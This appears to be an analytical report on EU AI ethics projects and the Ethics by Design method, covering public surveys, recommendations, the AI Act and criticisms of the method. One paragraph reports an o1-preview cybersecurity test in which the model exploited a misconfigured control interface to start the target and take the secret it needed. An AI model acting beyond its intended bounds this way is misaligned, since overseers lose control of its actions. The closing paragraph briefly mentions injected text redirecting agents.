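Jansen and colleagues wrote that studies tended to agree that low- and middle-skilled jobs were most at risk from automation and that high-skilled jobs were at low risk. Language models can now do skilled work such as writing computer code, drafting contracts and producing marketing copy. This makes the work of programmers and lawyers look less safe from automation than those studies suggested, though it doesn't show that they have lost their jobs.

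The analysis also warned that people could use AI to write malware and automate break-ins. Jansen and colleagues assumed that individuals, groups or governments would be behind such attacks. *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which the o1-preview model had to break into a target program that had failed to start because of a bug. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the test network, used it to start a new copy of the target, and obtained the secret text needed to pass the test. No malicious user had asked for this exploit, which stayed inside the test environment.

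Three passages are too few to establish a success rate for ATE. In each, the team named a real issue, but later developments cast doubt on a detail: when AGI might arrive, whose jobs AI could affect, or whether an attack needs a person behind it. Even the half page on AGI mentions badly designed goals and runaway self-improvement. This is mildly encouraging for ATE as a way of finding issues, but less so for using forecasts to decide which issues can wait.

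### Asking the public

SIENNA also commissioned the polling company Kantar to telephone about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries in March and April 2019. Seven were in the EU, and the others were Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots* (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019) reported that half of respondents had heard or read at least a fair amount about AI. On average across the countries, 61% expected wider use of intelligent machines at work to increase inequality between rich and poor, and 55% expected people to have less control over their decisions. Even so, more respondents were positive than negative about the overall impact.

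Only 29% of respondents supported human-looking robots in workplaces and public places, while 52% opposed them. 72% opposed allowing people to have a robot as a romantic partner. South Korea was the only country where more people favoured human-looking robots than opposed them, by 52% to 25%.

The survey also asked whether machines would be able to replace professionals such as scientists, doctors and lawyers within twenty years. Overall, 53% of respondents thought so, but only about three in ten Germans and Swedes agreed. The public as a whole apparently considered skilled work less safe than was suggested by the studies Jansen and colleagues had relied on.

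In a foreword added in 2020, Brey warned readers not to treat the results as answers to policy questions. The interviews were meant to last about 15 minutes and covered all three of SIENNA's technologies, so some respondents had five minutes or less to think about AI and robots. The averages also give each country equal weight, so Greece counts as much as the United States.

SIENNA held day-long workshops with citizens in five countries to get more considered opinions, and reported the results in *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to AI and robotics* (2019). But the team finished the survey, the workshop report and the ethical analysis in the same month, so the public's answers could influence only the project's later guidance.

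### From analysis to practical guidance

SIENNA had planned to follow its analysis with a code of conduct for AI researchers. But by 2020, governments and other organisations had published so many codes that stakeholders advised the project not to add another. The stakeholders wanted detailed, practical help. *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics* (Brey, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a general strategy and a design method. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) expanded these into six documents.

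The strategy gives researchers, users, regulators, educators, the media and the general public a role in making AI ethical. The other documents offer guidance for some of these groups. One explains Ethics by Design, and another sets out 27 research ethics guidelines under headings such as fairness and transparency. A third recommends teaching ethics within computer science degrees and uses a Harvard course module as a model.

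The proposal for industry is more ambitious. An AI product would get one ethical certificate when its maker finishes it and another confirming that it remains ethical once installed in a workplace. The second certificate makes sense because the same system can be harmless in one workplace and intrusive in another. Staff could also earn professional certificates. Resseguier and colleagues hoped that customers would demand certified products, making certification profitable for developers. The scheme therefore depends on buyers caring enough to pay for certification, which a voluntary label can't guarantee.

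The last document criticises the approach behind much of the rest, arguing that AI ethics relies too heavily on abstract principles, which are poorly suited to deep social and political problems. It recommends more attention to context and relationships. SIENNA presented this as a complement to its principles, but it is also a fair criticism of a method that starts from a checklist of values.

The work on the other two technologies led to ethics guidelines for human enhancement and a proposed international code of conduct for sharing genomic data. In CORDIS's *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies*, Brey said the enhancement guidelines were particularly necessary because none existed. SIENNA's *Public views of human enhancement technologies in 11 EU and non-EU countries* (2020) and *Public views on genetics, genomics and gene editing* (2020) report the results of Kantar's opinion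 surveys in the same 11 countries.

### SHERPA's studies and recommendations

SHERPA began with organisations that already used AI and big data. Its researchers carried out ten case studies and wrote five scenarios about future policy problems. The case study subjects listed in CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* include insurance, electricity grids, a large agricultural multinational and four European cities. The team also analysed human rights law and how attackers can compromise AI systems.

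SHERPA then consulted people through interviews, an online survey, focus groups, a stakeholder board and a Delphi study. In the first Delphi round, it asked experts to name the three most important ethical or human rights issues, assess existing ways of dealing with them and propose better ones. It also asked which criteria society should use to choose between measures. This last question matters because a government can't tell from a list of concerns what to do first. Readers of SIENNA's catalogue face the same difficulty.

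Bhalla and Stahl, who worked on the project, describe nine recommendations. Several have a clear addressee:

- **The EU** should adopt binding rules for AI and create an independent agency for it.
- **The European Commission** should promote Ethics by Design among the researchers it funds, who in SHERPA's view lacked ethical awareness and guidance.
- **Standardisation committees** should include ethicists and bring human rights into AI standards.
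- **Organisations that build or use AI** should appoint an AI ethics officer, because often nobody is responsible for the subject.
- **Schools, universities and other educators** should teach AI ethics and human rights.

The remaining three are for policymakers and developers more generally. SHERPA wanted them to define AI by its ethically relevant features, such as opacity, to agree on a minimum standard for AI impact assessments, and to check machine learning systems for security weaknesses. The security checks support the others, since a privacy or fairness safeguard is of little use if an attacker can manipulate the system.

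The studies support some of these recommendations better than others. Bhalla and Stahl say that the stakeholder board raised the need for education and that the team explored it further in nearly all of its studies. The standards proposal met a more basic obstacle because, as SHERPA acknowledged, people find it hard to agree on what ethical AI is.

### Who used the results?

Most of the evidence of uptake comes from the projects themselves. SATORI reported that it had inspired a new organisation in Serbia and that Twente was using the SATORI standard to restructure its ethics committees. SIENNA estimated that it had reached more than five million people, but this figure does not measure whether any of them changed what they did. *Sustainability plan* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues, 2021) lists training for the European Commission, policy briefs and contributions to public consultations.

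SATORI's framework has had some use outside the project. UNE, Spain's standards body, published it as a national document, *Ethics assessment for research and innovation*, in July 2018. Malsch and colleagues chose it for their work on nanomaterials and asked 14 nanosafety experts how they expected to use the team's tools. Seven expected to use them as part of risk governance and four for screening, but none expected to carry out a full assessment with them. After discussions with African participants, Malsch and colleagues concluded that their tools might need changes to suit settings outside Europe. The Danish Board of Technology had advertised the framework itself as adaptable to different cultures in *First international ethics assessment pre-standard for Research & Innovation*.

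SIENNA's most important claimed result is that the Commission would use the project's guidelines for AI and human enhancement, and its Ethics by Design method, to review proposals for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Brey expected this to affect hundreds of projects. SHERPA had also recommended using Ethics by Design in this way, so both projects share the credit.

The effect of SHERPA's larger proposals is harder to trace. The EU adopted binding rules, the AI Act, in 2024, but the Commission had announced its plans for legislation in a white paper in February 2020, and many others were calling for it. The EU set up an AI Office inside the Commission instead of an independent agency. SHERPA reports that it contributed to a standard for health and wellness apps, which has an annex on ethics, and that its members sat on national committees that follow international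 work on AI standards.

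## How does Ethics by Design turn moral values into tasks for AI developers?

Ethics by Design for AI (EbD-AI) starts from six moral values, derives requirements from each, and gives developers tasks for meeting those requirements in every phase of building an AI system. Brey and his colleagues developed it because few engineers have training in ethics, and a principle such as fairness doesn't specify what they should do next.

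The method went through several versions. For SHERPA, Lundgren, Brey and colleagues (2019) wrote *Guidelines for the development and the use of SIS*, which has one set of "operational", or ready-to-use, guidelines for people who develop AI and big data systems and another for people who use them. SIENNA expanded this work into a design method in 2020 and revised it in 2021, by which time Brandt Dainow, Brey's colleague at Twente, had joined. Dainow and Brey (2021) then adapted the method for researchers applying for Horizon Europe funding in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*. They finished this guidance note in November 2021 and presented the method to other scholars in a journal article that went online in 2023.

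Jansen and colleagues point out that some computer scientists use "ethics by design" to describe machines that can reason about the ethics of their own decisions. In EbD-AI, people do the moral reasoning while they build the system.

### Six values

The method assumes that design choices carry values. An app that collects and passes on personal information without consent violates privacy almost regardless of who uses it or why. Brey and Dainow accept that people can misuse a well-designed system, so designing for a value only makes the system more likely to respect that value in practice.

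The guidance note derives several requirements from each value:

| Value | One of its requirements |
|---|---|
| Human agency | The system must not manipulate people or deliberately foster addiction |
| Privacy and data governance | The system must use no more personal data than it needs |
| Fairness | Developers must say how they will make data about people representative |
| Individual, social and environmental well-being | Developers of media systems must assess whether these could amplify fake news |
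| Transparency | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Accountability and oversight | Developers must document how they will detect and stop harmful effects |

Dainow and Brey based the list on the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and also drew on documents from UNESCO, the OECD and the engineers' association IEEE. Their list leaves out one of the expert group's seven headings, technical robustness and safety. They cover safety under well-being and data security under privacy, but resistance to attack has no heading of its own. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide for companies applying to the Eurostars innovation programme, keeps all seven headings. It tells developers to account for people and other AI agents that may interact with the system in a hostile way.

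### From values to tasks

A team applies the method in five steps:

1. **Assessment:** compare the purpose of the system with the six values, and reconsider the purpose if it violates any of them.
2. **Instantiation:** decide which characteristics the values require of this particular system.
3. **Mapping:** turn those characteristics into features, limits and procedures. To avoid biased results, for example, the team plans a formal check of its data.
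4. **Application:** decide where each of these belongs in the team's usual way of working.
5. **Implementation:** carry out the plan, which is most of the work.

For the fourth step, Dainow and Brey provide a general model of AI development with six phases and 63 numbered tasks. Teams that work in short cycles can repeat the phases.

| Phase | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Consult people whom the system will affect |
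| Specification of requirements | 5 | Check whether the planned techniques are transparent enough |
| High-level design | 21 | Give a voice-controlled system a spoken emergency stop |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Test imported data for bias |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Let individuals see, correct and remove their data |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Test whether users realise that they are dealing with a machine |

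How demanding the tasks are depends on the system. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision, whereas one that manages appointments needs less transparency because it affects people less. Dainow and Brey set a stricter rule for objectives, writing that a project should not proceed if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the moral values.

SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation to the Commission, calls for guidelines that make clear who should do what and how. EbD-AI specifies what to do but mostly leaves each team to decide how, which is hard to avoid in a method for every kind of AI. For example, a developer who has to "check for algorithmic bias" still needs to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

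The last of the 63 tasks is to make a formal attempt to predict the consequences of the system's operations. In ATE, this would come near the beginning. Dainow and Brey recommend an ethical impact assessment in the second phase and cite SATORI's procedure as an example, but they give no advice on how to forecast.

### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose a team is building a chatbot for a bank's customers. Under the transparency requirement, customers must know they are dealing with an AI system.

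When the team specifies its objectives, it checks that the bank doesn't want customers to mistake the chatbot for an employee, because that would be deception. In the second phase, the team specifies that the chatbot must tell customers it is an AI system and that its interface and output should not make it seem human.

During high-level design, the team checks whether each planned feature could mislead customers. It might have to remove the chatbot's human name and photograph. The team also designs the notice that customers will see. Dainow and Brey warn that labelling the system a "chatbot" may not be enough, because some people don't know the word. The data phase has no related task. The programmers build the notice in the fifth phase, and in the sixth the team tests whether customers understand that they are not talking to a person. If they don't, the team treats this as a bug and fixes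 it.

The example shows the method at its best because the team can now measure a value that was vague, and it tests what people understand rather than whether a notice appears on the screen. However, Dainow and Brey set no pass mark, so if 90% of customers understand, the team has to decide whether that is enough.

### Is the method official?

As Brey and Dainow say, their method is the basis of guidance that the Commission published for its ethics review. But experts wrote the guidance at the Commission's request, and its second page carries a disclaimer that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". Horizon Europe applicants don't have to use the method, although the guidance contains many requirements with "MUST" in capitals.

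The binding part is the ethics review itself. Applicants fill in a table of ethics issues, which has nine questions on AI in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021). Four of them concern weapons and apply only to the European Defence Fund. The other five ask whether the project:

- involves AI at all
- could lead to discrimination or stigma
- interacts with, replaces or influences human decision-making
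- could harm society or the environment
- raises any other issue, such as deceptive AI or lifelike robots

An applicant who answers yes has to explain how the team will address the issue. For the question on decisions, this includes how people will keep "meaningful control" over the most important aspects. The Commission recommends Ethics by Design as a way to meet its requirements and tells applicants that it "will greatly facilitate your ethics compliance". The method is optional, but teams that don't use it still have to satisfy the reviewers.

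According to Fernandez-Ranada's *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), ethics experts screen the proposals and send serious or complex cases to at least four external experts, who can attach conditions to the grant. His slides quote two of the 63 tasks, on algorithmic bias and accessibility, to show applicants how to answer the question about discrimination, so the method reaches people who write proposals.

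It is less clear how much of Ethics by Design ends up in a proposal. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), each of the two sections of the self-assessment is limited to 5,000 characters, though applicants can add an annex. Reviewers also judge a plan for a system that usually doesn't exist yet. The Commission can check on a project later and, in severe cases, reduce or end the grant, but many projects may never face such a check.

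The term "Ethics by Design" has spread further than the tasks. Ljubljana recommends Ethics by Design for research on AI and on organoids (tissue grown to resemble an organ), but uses the term to mean little more than planning for ethics early and obtaining approvals in time. AI4People, a European initiative on AI ethics, aligned its definition with the note's in *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) and called the note a Commission paper.

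### An old guide and a new law

The Commission's self-assessment guide dates from July 2021, and both Fernandez-Ranada and Ljubljana still treated that version as current in spring 2026. The guide's reading list includes the EU's AI Act only as a proposal, although the Act entered into force in August 2024. Eureka has updated its own guide and advises applicants with AI projects to read about the Act. Fernandez-Ranada's slides from March 2026 include one on AI with only the words "Coming up", so new material may have been planned.

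The guidance note is still at version 1.0, and its chapter on privacy contains two reviewers' comments left in by mistake, one of which begins "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts". The Commission has revised other guidance on AI. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) reports new recommendations on generative AI in May 2026, but these concern how researchers use such tools.

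The Act and EbD-AI share some requirements, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI and providing for human oversight. But the Act imposes legal duties that depend on how risky the use is, whereas EbD-AI applies the same six values to every system and has no legal force. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research and most development work before a product reaches the market, so ethics review covers many projects that it doesn't. A team that plans to sell its system needs to consider both, because Dainow and Brey wrote the note before the Act was final, and completing their tasks doesn't establish compliance with the Act.

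### Three criticisms

Critics have told Brey and Dainow that the method fixes its values in advance. The two reply that they chose the six values because international bodies broadly agree on them, and that teams may add or remove values. But these bodies mostly agree on words, and the hard cases arise when values conflict. For example, a team may need to record people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, but protecting privacy is a reason not to collect that information. Dainow and Brey write that developers should deal with bias "without harming privacy rights", but they don't say what to do when that is impossible. A team that adds a seventh value also has to work out its requirements and tasks without help from the method.

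Jansen and colleagues describe an alternative, a 2021 IEEE standard under which the team and its stakeholders first work out which values the product affects and then derive requirements. This suits unusual products better, but the team gets no ready-made tasks. Brey and Dainow's fixed list is probably more useful for a small research group without an ethicist.

A second criticism is that developers who apply set principles have little room to reflect or discover new problems. Brey and Dainow answer by separating routine issues from special ones. Biased data can turn up in almost any project, so they want teams to handle it routinely. An ethical impact assessment early in the project, preferably by an ethicist working with the developers, should find the special issues. This is a good division of labour, but it depends on an assessment that teams can skip. In the guidance note, the assessment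 is only "recommended", and an ethicist does it "if available".

The third complaint is that the method is too cumbersome. Brey and Dainow fairly reply that nobody can deal with ethics seriously by reading a one-page document, and that developers only have to learn the method once. They add that half a percent of a project lasting several person-years could amount to weeks or even months, but this is too optimistic. A person-year is about 220 working days, so half a percent of five person-years is between five and six days. Divided among 63 tasks, that is around 40 minutes each, and a formal bias assessment alone could take much longer. A project would need about 18 person-years before half a percent came to a month's work. EbD-AI may well be worth the effort, but it takes a larger share of a project's time than Brey and Dainow suggest.

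Jansen and colleagues expected significant resistance from developers, whose work would become more burdensome, and warned that teams might have to replace some of their tools. They also expected companies to be reluctant to impose changes that might drive away their best programmers. They advised companies to let those programmers lead the change.

### Does it change what developers build?

There appears to be no independent test of whether EbD-AI leads to better systems. Brey and Dainow consider it the best way to bring ethics into AI development, but they support this by explaining its advantages, not by comparing results. In October 2021, Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that there were few actual use cases. They reported two training courses that month, which 39 and 31 people attended, a little over half and a little under half of those who had registered. Attendance shows some interest,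 but not what the participants did afterwards.

A researcher could test the method by giving several teams the same assignment. Some would use EbD-AI, while the others would get the same amount of extra time to spend on ethics as they saw fit. Without that extra time, any improvement by the EbD-AI teams might come merely from paying more attention to ethics. Evaluators who didn't know which team had built which system could then measure how many users realised they were dealing with a machine, or how error rates differed between groups of people.

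### General-purpose models and agents

Dainow and Brey's examples are systems with a known purpose, such as approving loans. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of possible uses, so its developer can't compare each one with the six values. A team that builds a product on such a model can assess the product's purpose, but it usually can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't do much of the data phase.

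In the guidance note, Dainow and Brey hold organisations responsible for the ethics of any AI system they use, even if someone else built it. They advise buyers to choose the product that best meets the requirements and to ask the seller for documentation. Asking works only if the seller is willing to answer, and a university research group has little influence over a company with millions of customers.

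The note separates developers from users, but it doesn't divide the 63 tasks between a model's maker and the teams that build on it. ATE's three levels could help divide the work. The company that makes the model would deal with problems common to most uses, the team that builds a product on it with the problems of that product, and the organisation that deploys the product with those of its particular use.

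The rule about human decisions is harder to adapt. Under the note, AI must not decide fundamental personal, social or political matters "without human oversight and possibilities for redress". This seems to let a system make such decisions if somebody supervises it and the people affected can appeal. Brey and Dainow's 2023 article is stricter and requires that a human always make the final decision on important personal, moral or political matters.

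Either rule is easy to apply to a loan, because each applicant gets one decision. An AI agent that works on a task for hours takes many small steps, such as opening records and sending messages, and several steps together may amount to the important decision. The agent saves little time if a person has to approve every step, and people who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them. If the person approves only the final result, the agent may already have deleted a file or written to a customer. It would make more sense to require approval before any action that is hard to reverse or seriously affects someone else.

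Agents also complicate the requirement from the chatbot example. The person instructing an agent knows that it is AI, but a stranger who receives its email may not. Dainow and Brey forbid deceiving anyone the system affects, which would include the stranger, but their final test covers only users' understanding. A team building an agent should also test whether recipients understand.

Other tasks suit agents well, including keeping logs, letting people override the system and monitoring it after release. The largest gap is the lack of a heading on robustness. An agent that reads websites and emails may come across text that an attacker wrote to redirect it, and none of the 63 tasks explicitly includes testing for this.
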